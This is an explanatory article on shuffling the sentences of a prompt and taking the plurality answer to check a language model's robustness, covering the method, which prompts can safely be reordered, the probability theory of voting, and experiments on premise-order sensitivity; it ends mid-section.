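# Shuffling a prompt and taking the majority answer as a robustness check for language models

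## How the shuffled-prompt vote works

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, called the prompt. If the prompt contains some facts and a question, the continuation is the model's answer. To check this answer with a shuffled-prompt vote, a user puts the facts in many random orders, gives each version to the model separately, and takes the most common answer.

The check exists because changing the order of the facts in a prompt can change a model's answer. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) audited 18 models that accept both text and images. Their opening example is a question about which film featured Freida Pinto as Usha Vance. Presenting the same evidence in three orders produced three different answers, only one of which was correct.

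The order of premises should make no difference to a logical conclusion. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-line example: if A then B; if B then C; A is true. C follows in all six orders of the lines. But on a longer problem of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo reached the conclusion when the rules were in the order of the proof and replied that it could not reach it when they were shuffled.

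### Where the vote comes from

A model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities. The software can either take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). In sampling, each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the most probable token, and a high one spreads it more evenly. With sampling, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

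Chain of thought is text in which the model works through intermediate steps before giving a final answer. In 2022 users had to prompt the model for it, usually with worked examples. That is now often unnecessary. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* describes thinking as always on, with the model determining how much to do.

The voting step dates to 2022, when *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues) proposed sampling many outputs instead of taking the single greedy one. The method prompts the model with worked examples so that it reasons in writing, then ignores the reasoning in the sampled outputs and returns the most common final answer.

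An example from Wang and colleagues shows why voting over sampled outputs might help. Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far apart are the stops? The greedy output subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40. One sampled output computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25, and another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25. Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one correct answer. They hypothesized that a model's mistakes are less likely to produce the same wrong number, so agreement between different routes should raise confidence in an answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that output scored 74.1%, so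 they kept the plain count.

In self-consistency, all 40 samples answer the same prompt, so their variety comes entirely from the random draw of tokens. The shuffled-prompt vote counts answers in the same way but adds a second source of variety by reordering the prompt's sentences. Suppose a model applies the number in one sentence to another because the two are adjacent. Every sample from the original prompt is exposed to that error, but many of the shuffled versions separate the two sentences. The hope is that errors of this kind will produce different wrong answers across the shuffles while the correct answer stays the same. There is no particular reason to expect reordering to fix an error with another cause, such as a misread word.

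### The procedure

Take a prompt with an instruction, some sentences of fact and a question.

1. Split the prompt into sentences. The instruction and the final question keep their places in every version.
2. Check that the other sentences can change places without changing the correct answer. If they can't, reword them until they can, or don't use the method.
3. Draw n different orders of those sentences at random, each order as likely as any other. Reject duplicates.
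4. Send each version to the model in a fresh conversation, so that no earlier answer is in view.
5. Extract the final answer from each reply and normalise it, so that "$470", "470 dollars" and "470.00" all count as 470.
6. Count the votes for each answer. Report the answer with the most votes and its agreement, which is its votes divided by n.

People often call the winner the majority answer, but it needs only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer. If two answers tie for the lead, the user reports a tie or draws more shuffled orders. A reply with no readable answer still counts in n, because dropping it would overstate the agreement.

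A prompt with k movable sentences has k! possible orders, which is 6 for three sentences, 120 for five, and 40,320 for eight. The vote doesn't require all of them, and how many are worth running depends largely on what each call costs. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, used 50 per problem, the original order plus 49 others. Paruchuri and colleagues used six. When fewer than six distinct orders were possible, they ran all of them and repeated some. They also fixed the orders before running any model and reused them for all 18 models, so no model got an easier set than another.

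Normalising the answers takes care. Wang and colleagues used examples to prompt their models to end with "The answer is", then read off what came next. If the shuffle moves the options in a multiple-choice question, the letter B stands for different things in different versions, so Paruchuri and colleagues mapped each letter back to its option before comparing answers.

### Which prompts may be shuffled

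Step 2 is the most important step. The method needs a meaning-preserving reordering, one that leaves the correct answer unchanged. If a shuffle changes the correct answer, a model that answers every version correctly will produce a split vote, and the user will mistake its accuracy for instability.

Independent facts can usually be shuffled without changing the meaning. Tao's problems are among the clearest examples. Each one lists values of functions, such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4, and asks for G(F(3)). The answer is −2 in any order, because each line is complete in itself and the list implies only an "and" between lines. Ordinary language can come close to this. *Context Convergence Improves Answering Inferential Questions* (2026) uses passages made of separately written hints about an answer, and therefore treats their sentences as reorderable.

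Most prose is less obliging. A pronoun takes its meaning from an earlier sentence, so "she paid half of it" may point to another person and another sum after a shuffle. Words like "then", "the remaining" and "also" lean on whatever came before. A definition such as "call the larger tank T" may turn up after the sentence that uses it; a careful reader can recover, but the version is now harder for reasons unrelated to the facts. In a recipe or a set of installation steps the order is itself part of the content. So is the order of events in a story, as a very small one shows:

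> Maya has 10 coins. Maya spends half of her coins. Maya finds 4 coins. How many coins does Maya have?

The answer is 9. Swapping the second and third sentences gives Maya 14 coins before she spends half, so the answer becomes 7. The order matters because readers assume the sentences describe events in sequence, even though none contains "then" or a pronoun that refers to something outside its own sentence.

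A problem's wording can also indicate the order of events. In one problem that Chen and colleagues reordered, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills. After getting home, he uses half of the remaining bills to make a payment, then triples his money, then changes everything into 5-dollar bills. The text then mentions that he lost 10 bills while getting home. That last phrase places the loss before the payment, so the 50 bills become 40, then 20, then 60, which makes $1,200, or 240 five-dollar bills. All four models they tested solved the original and failed this version. The reply they print subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gets 290. Without "while getting home", 290 would be the natural answer, so a few words can determine whether a reordering preserves the problem or changes it.

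A reasonable way to screen a single prompt is to check whether each movable sentence still states the same fact when read alone, and then whether any of the sentences report events whose order matters. The Maya sentences pass the first test but fail the second. Replacing a pronoun with a name, or "then" with a date, often fixes a sentence that fails. The unshuffled prompt should then use the new wording too, because otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of rewording with the effect of reordering.

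Researchers who build test sets do this at larger scale and discard the items that can't be shuffled safely. Chen and colleagues started from GSM8K problems of at least five sentences and discarded those with no alternative order that kept the answer, such as problems that follow a chain of events. They kept the last sentence in place, allowed small edits for grammar, and checked by hand that the answer still held. This left 220 problems. Paruchuri and colleagues had to remove questions that refer to an image by its position, since "the second picture" means a different image after a shuffle. They removed 52 of 70 questions from Mantis-Eval and 5 of 200 from MedFrameQA, both of which are sets of questions about several images at once.

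A second model can do part of the screening. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an IBM tool that makes small edits to prompts, including one that reorders how a task is framed. Tran used a separate judge model to check whether the edits preserved meaning, and also recorded how much each edit changed the text, because approving near-identical text shows very little about the judge. The judge gave a "same meaning" verdict 67% of the time on average for edits meant to preserve meaning, against 15% for edits meant to change the content. It can therefore tell the two apart, but it makes mistakes. One rewrite turned "What is the capital of France" into a question that begins "Why did the capital of France", and the judge rated the meaning as unchanged. The percentages are rough because Tran tested only six texts. When the answer to a prompt matters, a judge model is better used as a first filter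 than as the final check.

### A worked example

Here is a problem with five movable sentences, lettered for reference, and a question that stays at the end.

> (A) The library owns 60 novels. (B) The library owns half as many atlases as novels. (C) The library owns 10 more cookbooks than atlases. (D) Rebinding one atlas costs 5 dollars. (E) Rebinding one cookbook costs 8 dollars. How much does it cost to rebind every atlas and every cookbook?

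There are 30 atlases and 40 cookbooks, so the cost is 30 × 5 + 40 × 8 = 470 dollars. Each sentence fixes a number or a relation between numbers without help from its neighbours, and nothing happens in time. All 120 orders therefore have the answer 470. Three of them, each followed by the same question, are:

- **D E A B C:** Rebinding one atlas costs 5 dollars. Rebinding one cookbook costs 8 dollars. The library owns 60 novels. The library owns half as many atlases as novels. The library owns 10 more cookbooks than atlases.
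- **E A C D B:** Rebinding one cookbook costs 8 dollars. The library owns 60 novels. The library owns 10 more cookbooks than atlases. Rebinding one atlas costs 5 dollars. The library owns half as many atlases as novels.
- **C E D B A:** The library owns 10 more cookbooks than atlases. Rebinding one cookbook costs 8 dollars. Rebinding one atlas costs 5 dollars. The library owns half as many atlases as novels. The library owns 60 novels.

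In the second version, the cookbooks come up before the number of atlases is known, and the only count available is 60. This can lead to a kind of failure that Chen and colleagues describe. In a problem about pets, GPT-3.5-turbo reached a quantity it could not yet compute and used the number from the previous step instead. The same error here would give 70 cookbooks and a total of 30 × 5 + 70 × 8 = 710.

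The votes below are invented to show the arithmetic. No model produced them. They cover the original order and 19 others.

| Answer | Orders that drew it (invented) | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 470 | ABCDE, ABDCE, DEABC, EDBAC, CBADE, BCADE, DABEC, EABDC, CDBAE, BDCAE, ADBCE, CEABD, DBCEA, EBADC | 14 |
| 710 | ACBDE, DACEB, EACDB, ACEBD | 4 |
| 440 | BAEDC, CEDBA | 2 |

The plurality answer is 470, with 14 of 20 votes, or 70% agreement. The votes for 440 come from swapping the two prices. In all four orders that produced 710, C comes straight after A, and B comes later. Only 12 of the 120 possible orders fit this pattern, so a sample of 20 should contain about two of them, but this one happens to contain four. A different sample could easily have produced 80% agreement from a model with the same weakness.

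### Choosing an answer and measuring stability

Such a table has two uses. The first is to choose an answer, which depends only on the top row. The user would choose 470 whether it had 14 votes or all 20.

The other is to measure how stable the answer is from the split of the votes, which doesn't require knowing the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found on GSM8K that agreement among samples was highly correlated with accuracy, and suggested low agreement as a sign that a model is unsure. Answers with high agreement can still be wrong. Paruchuri and colleagues use a stricter measure, counting a question as flipped if even one of its six orders draws a different answer. The library problem flips by that standard, and it would also flip at 19 votes to 1, so the flip measure keeps less information than agreement does. Adding more orders can also raise the flip measure but never lower it.

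Both measures describe only the model's answers. A model that returns 470 every time may still process the versions quite differently. Tao found that, among 16 small models, the more accurate ones tended to have internal representations that were further apart for different prompt orders.

A split vote doesn't prove that order caused the split, because sampling alone can change an answer. Setting the temperature to zero used to be the obvious remedy, but many leading models no longer allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting whenever the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra always does. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page says the temperature must be 1.0 or left unset. The remaining option is to run a control, as Paruchuri and colleagues did. They sent the same order six times, measured how often the answer changed, and subtracted that rate from the flip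 rate across six different orders. They treat the difference as an estimate of the effect of order, and note that it can be negative where sampling noise dominates.

For the library problem, the control would be 20 runs of the prompt in its original order. If 19 of them gave 470, the change in order would be the more likely cause of the drop to 14 under shuffling. If only 14 did, shuffling would have produced no more disagreement than repeating the same prompt.

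## What the mathematics of voting can and cannot guarantee

A shuffled-prompt vote draws samples from a probability distribution, and most of its strengths and weaknesses follow from which distribution that is. Write p(y | order) for the probability that a model gives answer y when the sentences come in a particular order. Because of sampling, it is often neither 0 nor 1. For a prompt with k movable sentences, the average over all k! orders is

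q(y) = (1/k!) × the sum of p(y | order) over all orders.

If a user picks an order at random and calls the model once, q(y) is the probability of getting answer y. Each vote is therefore a draw from q. The draws are independent, because every call starts a fresh conversation with a newly drawn order. (Rejecting duplicate orders makes them slightly dependent, but the effect is small.)

### Which answer the vote settles on

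As votes accumulate, each answer's share approaches its probability q(y), by the law of large numbers. If a single answer has the highest q(y), this modal answer becomes increasingly likely to win. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this in *When More Sampling Hurts* for repeated answers to one unchanged prompt. Their proof also applies to shuffled prompts because it requires only independent draws from a fixed distribution. The result holds whichever answer is correct, so if the modal answer is wrong, extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win.

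Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time in 30% of the orders, and 20% of the time in the rest. Its probability of answering correctly in a random order is q(correct) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. Which answer leads depends on how the remaining 0.59 is divided among the wrong answers. If every error is the same wrong answer, that answer leads with 0.59. If the errors split evenly between three wrong answers, each has just under 0.20 and the correct answer leads.

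| | All errors on one answer | Errors split evenly three ways |
|---|---|---|
| Single-call accuracy | 41% | 41% |
| Chance that the correct answer wins with 21 votes | 20% | 75% |
| The same chance with unlimited votes | 0% | 100% |
| Agreement with unlimited votes | 59% | 41% |

With 101 votes, the 20% in the middle column falls to about 3%. A wrong answer can win in the long run only if it makes up more than about 70% of all the errors.

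With unlimited votes, agreement equals the q(y) of the winning answer, so the wrong consensus in the last row has the higher agreement. A user who saw only the two percentages would trust the wrong vote more.

Self-consistency, which repeats the original prompt, converges to the most probable answer for that one order. If the original order is a good one, where a single call is right 90% of the time, repeating it makes the correct answer nearly certain to win. But if all the errors fall on one wrong answer, the shuffled-prompt vote converges on that answer, because most of the other orders are bad. If the original order is a bad one and the errors split evenly among three answers, each wrong answer has a probability of 27% and the correct one 20%. Repeating the prompt then tends to produce a wrong winner, while shuffling leads to the correct one.

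If repeating a prompt and shuffling it produce different majority answers, a user can't determine from the votes which answer is correct. In the case where the original order is good, repeating the prompt gives the correct answer 90% of the time, and shuffling it gives a particular wrong answer 59% of the time. The counts would be the same if the 90% answer were wrong and the 59% answer correct.

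### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic guarantee for voting in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the votes are independent, so whether one voter is right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its accuracy rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy falls toward zero instead.

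How fast this happens depends on how far p is from one half. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that 51 voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 92.6% of the time. If p is 0.51 instead, the majority is correct 55.7% of the time with 51 voters and 73.7% of the time with 1,001.

Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers. List and Goodin extend the theorem to plurality votes over any number of options, with the weaker requirement that each voter be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. This is why the correct answer can win with q(correct) = 0.41 when the model's errors split three ways. However, a reliable result takes many more votes when one wrong option is nearly as likely as the correct one. When the probabilities are 0.40 for the correct option and 0.35 and 0.25 for two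 wrong ones, the correct option wins outright 41% of the time with 11 votes, 60.5% with 51, and 96.5% with 1,001.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a general lower bound on the probability that the correct answer wins. If there are M possible answers and the correct one's probability exceeds that of every other answer by at least θ, it gets the most votes out of n independent votes with probability at least 1 − (M − 1) × exp(−nθ²/2). In the three-way example, θ is 0.213 and M is 4, so with 200 votes the correct answer wins at least about 97% of the time. With 21 votes the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, although the true figure is 75%.

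For a single question, the shuffled-prompt vote meets the independence condition by design. The competence condition is harder to establish because it requires the correct answer to be the most common one, and a user can't verify that without already knowing the correct answer.

### When wrong answers split the vote

In the three-way example, the correct answer won although the model was no more accurate than before. Li and Li (2026) prove the general result behind this in *From Discovery to Decision*. Relabeling several wrong answers as one leaves the correct answer's votes unchanged and gives the merged answer at least as many votes as each answer that went into it. If the correct answer beats the merged one, it must also have beaten each of the answers it combines. Merging wrong answers can therefore turn a correct result into a wrong one but never the reverse, provided the merged answer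 does at least as well in ties. The argument applies to any sequence of votes, so the votes don't need to be independent.

The effect can be large. In Li and Li's calculation, each of 16 calls gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, no usable answer with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. The correct answer loses every tie. They then divide the 0.6 equally among more and more wrong answers:

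| Number of wrong answers | Probability of each | Plurality accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 0.300 | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0.150 | 53.0% |
| 8 | 0.075 | 71.9% |
| 16 | 0.038 | 83.0% |
| 32 | 0.019 | 88.7% |

Every row has the same single-call accuracy, 30%, and the same chance, 99.67%, that the correct answer appears at least once in the 16 calls. In the top row, the correct answer nearly always loses the vote even though it nearly always appears. If a wrong answer has five votes, the correct answer has one, and three calls remain, the correct answer can no longer win. Li and Li base a rule for stopping early on this kind of arithmetic.

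This is a calculation about probabilities, and Li and Li don't claim that shuffling an input splits one wrong answer into 32 different ones. Shuffling could also concentrate the errors on one answer, if many orders led to the same mistake. It did help in their word-sorting experiment, where plurality accuracy rose while single-call accuracy barely changed.

The wrong-answer collision, which is the probability that two sampled answers are the same wrong answer, cannot by itself predict how well a vote will do. Li and Li give a counterexample with two sets of probabilities, both with 0.30 for the correct answer. The wrong answers have probabilities of 0.29, 0.27, 0.12, 0.01 and 0.01 in set A, and 0.37, 0.11, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 in set B. The collision is slightly lower in B (0.166 against 0.172), but plurality accuracy over 16 calls is also lower (29.5% against 30.9%), because B's most likely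 wrong answer has a higher probability than A's. With unlimited votes, the correct answer would always win in A and always lose in B.

### Separating the effect of order from sampling noise

The 0.41 example can also show how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from order and how much from sampling. Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of these scores (their average squared distance from the mean) is 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242, and it divides exactly into two parts:

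- **Within orders:** the average of p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy in a given order. This is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.139.
- **Between orders:** the variance of p itself. This is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.41)² + 0.7 × (0.2 − 0.41)² = 0.103.

Order accounts for about 43% of the variance. The rest is variance within each order, which comes from sampling and would be there even if order made no difference.

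Collecting one answer per order can't show how much of a model's variance is within orders and how much is between them. Suppose a second model is right 41% of the time in every order, so all of its variance is within orders. A third model is always right in 41% of the orders and always wrong in the rest, so all of its variance is between orders. If each model is called once on each of a few randomly chosen orders, all three produce practically the same pattern of right and wrong votes.

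The models can be distinguished when some orders are sampled more than once. In the original example, two answers to the same order are both correct with probability 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.271, compared with 0.41² = 0.168 for two answers to different orders. The difference, 0.103, is the variance in accuracy between orders. A user without an answer key can instead compare how often pairs of answers match. If all wrong answers are the same, the match rate is 72% for the same order and 52% for different orders.

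A control arm that repeats only the original prompt is simpler, but it measures the noise in that order alone. In this example, p(1 − p) would be 0.09 for a good order and 0.16 for a bad one, while the average across orders is 0.139. Paruchuri and colleagues repeated one order six times per question and could average such differences over many questions. For a single important question, repeating several orders a few times each is safer.

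Repeating orders has a price, as the standard error of the share of correct votes shows. Suppose a user can afford 20 calls:

| How the 20 calls are used | Variance of the share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 orders, once each | 0.242/20 = 0.012 | 11 points |
| 10 orders, twice each | 0.103/10 + 0.139/20 = 0.017 | 13 points |
| 1 random order, 20 times | 0.103 + 0.139/20 = 0.110 | 33 points |

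On a fixed budget, the best way to find the modal answer of q is to draw a new order for every call. Rejecting duplicate orders makes the estimate a little more precise. With 20 different orders out of a possible 120, it reduces the between-order part of the variance by 16% and the standard error from 11.0 to 10.6 points.

### Votes that share a cause

Twenty answers to one random order do so badly because they all depend on that order, so most are right if it is good and most are wrong if it is bad. Let r be the correlation between the correctness of two votes, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. For two answers to the same randomly chosen order, r is the share of the variance in correctness that comes from differences between orders, 0.103/0.242 = 0.43.

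The share of correct answers among n such votes varies as much as it would among

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Bay and Yearick trace this formula to survey sampling, where Leslie Kish used it in the 1960s to allow for the similarity of people from the same household. As n grows, the effective number of votes rises towards 1/r and never passes it. At r = 0.43, 20 votes are worth 2.2 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than about 2.4.

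This limit is about how precisely the votes measure average accuracy. Aksu proves a separate result about the accuracy of the majority. Suppose the voters share some circumstance that affects each voter's chance of being right, and their votes are independent once that circumstance is fixed. As the number of votes grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the circumstance pushes individual accuracy below one half. If the circumstance never does so, the chance of a wrong majority still approaches zero, and correlation only makes it fall more slowly. If it sometimes does, adding votes cannot bring that chance to zero.

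In the 0.41 example with all errors on one answer, repeating a single random order has an error floor of 70%, the share of bad orders. Using a new order for every vote removes order as a shared cause, but here it lowers accuracy in the long run. The vote now follows the average accuracy across orders, and because 0.41 is below one half, the vote is always wrong in the long run. If 60% of the orders were good instead of 30%, q(correct) would be 0.62. In the long run, repeating one random order would then be right 60% of the time, and the shuffled-prompt vote would always be right. On a question with two possible answers, shuffling helps in this way only if average accuracy across the orders is above one half.

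Shuffling doesn't remove other shared causes of error. Every vote on a question involves the same ambiguous word or the same fact that the model has learned wrongly, so errors can be shared even when the votes are independent draws from q. Suppose a test has two questions, each with only one possible wrong answer, and the model's q(correct) is 0.9 on one and 0.2 on the other. For either question, the votes are independent. But someone who sees one correct vote without knowing which question was asked should expect the next vote to be correct too, because the question was probably the easy one. Across the test, r is 0.49.

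Average accuracy on this test is 0.55. Applying Condorcet's theorem to that average would predict a correct majority more than 99% of the time with 1,001 votes. In fact, the majority vote gets one question right and one wrong, for an accuracy of 50%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* presents this problem as a dilemma. If an analyst treats the common causes as fixed, the votes become independent, but in some circumstances the voters are then more often wrong than right. If the analyst averages over the causes, the voters may be competent overall, but their votes are no longer independent. The entry avoids the dilemma with a theorem that has a more modest conclusion. If helpful circumstances are suitably more common than misleading ones, majority accuracy still rises with the number of voters, but only toward the probability that the circumstances are helpful plus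 half the probability that they are neutral.

Average accuracy and r don't determine that limit. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review work showing that groups with the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy. As an invented example, two tests of two-answer questions both have an average accuracy of 0.75 and an r of 0.21. In the first, half the questions have a q(correct) of 0.95 and half have 0.55. In the second, 10% have 0.15 and 90% have about 0.817. With unlimited votes, the majority is right on every question in the first test and on 90% in the second.

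Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured shared errors in 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models gave yes-or-no verdicts on factual claims, maths solutions, computer programs and answers that might repeat a common misconception. Li and Hai assumed that each verdict depends on whether a hidden score crosses a cutoff, and estimated the correlation ρ between these scores, which is different from r and usually larger. Repeated samples from the same model had a median ρ of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. Taking a majority of three samples therefore reduced their measure of loss by only 0.001. Models from different families had an average ρ of 0.58 to 0.60, so their errors also overlapped heavily.

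For voters with accuracy p above one half, the error floor in this model is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single voter with p = 0.8 is wrong 20% of the time. The majority vote of an unlimited number of such voters would still be wrong about 14% of the time at ρ = 0.6, and about 18% at ρ = 0.84. These are hard conditions for a vote, because every wrong vote on a yes-or-no question goes to the same answer. Li and Hai also repeated their prompts without reordering them, so their figures don't measure what shuffling would add.

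### The modal ceiling and the correlation ceiling

With enough votes, plurality accuracy on a test approaches the share of questions whose modal answer is correct, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling. They contrast it with coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sampled answer is correct. If the model sometimes answers a question correctly but gives a particular wrong answer more often, coverage on that question approaches 100% as samples are added, while plurality accuracy approaches zero.

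Bay and Yearick measured the gap in public records of repeated answers from Meta's Llama models, all released in 2024. The largest gap was on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where a small model (Llama-3.2-1B) had answered each problem 256 times. Single-call accuracy was about 27%. Coverage reached 88%, but plurality accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3-8B had 77% single-call accuracy and 100% coverage, and the vote levelled off at 87%. The larger Llama-3-70B improved from 93% with one call to 97% with the vote.

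The title *When More Sampling Hurts* fits the questions whose most common answer is wrong, but on average voting helped in all three of these cases. The MATH-500 records also show how much plurality voting gains when errors are scattered across different answers. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so over half of the 45% came from problems where the correct answer got less than half the votes in the long run but still more than any other answer.

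Li and Li found a similar plateau with Llama-3-70B on 128 problems sampled from MATH, the larger dataset from which MATH-500 was drawn. Increasing the number of calls from 16 to 1,024 raised coverage from 80.0% to 95.2%, but plurality accuracy stayed near 60%.

Bay and Yearick's other limit, the correlation ceiling, applies the previous section's 1/r to a whole test. Across the GSM8K and MATH records, r was between 0.41 and 0.61, mostly because some problems are much harder than others. For estimating a model's average accuracy on problems of this kind, 10,000 answers to one problem provide only about as much information as two independent observations. Adding more problems therefore improves the estimate more than collecting more answers to the same ones.

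A vote can keep improving after the number of answers passes the correlation ceiling, 1/r. On MATH-500, r was 0.40, which puts the ceiling at 2.5, yet plurality accuracy kept rising until about 64 answers. Bay and Yearick distinguish two ceilings for this reason. The correlation ceiling limits how well repeated answers measure average accuracy, while the modal answers limit how often a vote is right.

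They also tested whether repeated answers to the same problem were correlated beyond what its difficulty would explain. Over five separate sessions with MATH-500, the model's success rate on each problem barely changed, and the remaining correlation was about 0.0007. Repeated answers to an unchanged prompt therefore behaved almost exactly like independent draws from a fixed distribution, even though across the whole test they tended strongly to be wrong on the same problems.

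A shuffled-prompt vote also has a modal ceiling, which may be higher or lower than the original prompt's because the vote draws answers from q instead of the distribution for one order. Bay and Yearick predict that spreading a model's answers more widely, for instance by varying the prompt, will raise the ceiling. They propose a test of this prediction but do not run it.

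## Experiments that change the order of the input

Shuffling a prompt can change the majority answer only if the model's answers depend on order. Researchers have measured that dependence by reordering an input, collecting one answer for each order, and scoring each answer separately.

### Premises and school problems

Chen and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment in 2024 with logic problems made of nonsense words. Each problem lists facts such as "Alice is kone" and rules such as "If feg and tess, then rabe", and asks for a proof of a conclusion. The conclusion always follows, and an answer counts as correct only if every step of the proof is valid, so a model can't score by guessing "yes". The proofs need between 4 and 12 rules, and each problem appears with 0, 5 or 10 extra rules that the proof doesn't use. There are 200 problems for each proof length, and presenting each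 one in five orders at each number of extra rules gives 27,000 prompts.

The five orders differ in how closely they follow the proof. Kendall's tau measures this by taking every pair of rules and subtracting the share of pairs that have swapped places from the share that haven't. It is 1 when the rules come in the order in which the proof uses them, −1 when they come in exactly the reverse order, and 0 when half the pairs have swapped. These are the percentages of valid proofs for problems with 12 rules and no distractions:

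| Model | 1 (proof order) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5 | 76.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the list moved away from that order. GPT-4-turbo did worst at 0.5, where three quarters of the pairs of rules are still in proof order. It did better when the list was fully reversed, perhaps because a reversed list suits a proof that works back from the conclusion. A small change in order can therefore hurt performance more than a large one.

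The most common error was inventing a fact. The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, and when the next rule needed a fact they hadn't established, they sometimes made it up. For PaLM 2-L, invented facts made 8.5% of proofs wrong when the rules were listed in proof order and 30% when that order was reversed.

Models often make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt, which could have explained the apparent effect of rule order. To check, Chen and colleagues gave PaLM 2-L 12 relevant rules and 10 distracting ones, and moved the relevant rules as a block to the beginning, middle or end. Across the three locations, the model produced valid proofs for 35% to 36.5% of problems when the relevant rules were in the order the proof uses them, and for 16% to 19.5% when they were reversed or shuffled. The block's location made almost no difference, at least in prompts of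 no more than 300 tokens.

A random shuffle would probably do less damage than the reordering of school problems in the same study, because some of the orders used there were already known to make a model fail. For each problem, a program tried alternative orders until one caused a failure. If that order preserved the correct answer, the researchers could use it in the version they wrote by hand.

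On the 220 problems, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, PaLM 2-L's from 86.4% to 79.5%, Gemini 1.0 Pro's from 80.5% to 69.1% and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. Chen and colleagues also give each model's accuracy on the reordered versions of problems it had originally solved. Converting these percentages to counts shows what happened to the individual problems:

| Model | Right in both orders | Right only in the original | Right only when reordered | Wrong in both |
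|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 186 | 21 | 1 | 12 |
| PaLM 2-L | 167 | 23 | 8 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 132 | 45 | 20 | 23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 96 | 52 | 18 | 54 |

With the order changed, GPT-3.5-turbo failed 52 problems it had solved before and solved 18 it had failed, so its result changed on 70 of the 220 problems, or 32%. Its accuracy fell by only about 15 points, because the gains offset some of the losses. A comparison of average scores can therefore badly understate how often order changes the result. The models ran at temperature zero, so sampling probably accounts for little of the change.

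A user of the shuffled-prompt vote should avoid some of these reorderings. Of the errors GPT-4-turbo made on reordered problems that it had solved in their original order, 45% came from overlooking the order of events. Screening out sentences that report events would remove many such cases, and accuracy might drop less on the remaining prompts.

### Larger inputs and newer models

In *Prompt Phrase Ordering Using Large Language Models in HPC*, Thomason and Klasky of Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested every permutation of a prompt's independent phrases. They used a Llama 3 model on two tasks, GSM8K and summarising database metadata, and found that phrase order significantly affected performance. They also compared orders by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two orders have different phrases. Reordering a successful prompt didn't reliably produce another successful one, and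 the scores often moved almost at random. This is a reason to sample orders widely instead of making small adjustments to one that seems to work.

Order matters more when a problem takes more steps. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, generated arithmetic problems in which some quantities are given and each of the others is calculated from one or two earlier ones. They listed the statements in the order of the solution, in random order or in reverse. DeepSeek-math-7B-base, a small open model, did best in the solution order, and its performance dropped more in the other two orders as the depth of the problem increased. Chen and colleagues had found that the effect of order also grew with the length of their proofs.

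Yao and colleagues also showed that training can create sensitivity to order. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on two- and three-step problems whose statements always followed the order of the solution. On new problems in that order, it scored 100% at one step, 99% at two, 79.5% at three and 32% at four, but it did significantly worse when the order was random or reversed. When the training set also included shuffled copies of the problems with some irrelevant statements added, the model did well in all three orders.

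Those problems come from templates. For ordinary text, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *The Order Effect*, tested two of OpenAI's closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the true positives it finds. These are the results for prompts without worked examples:

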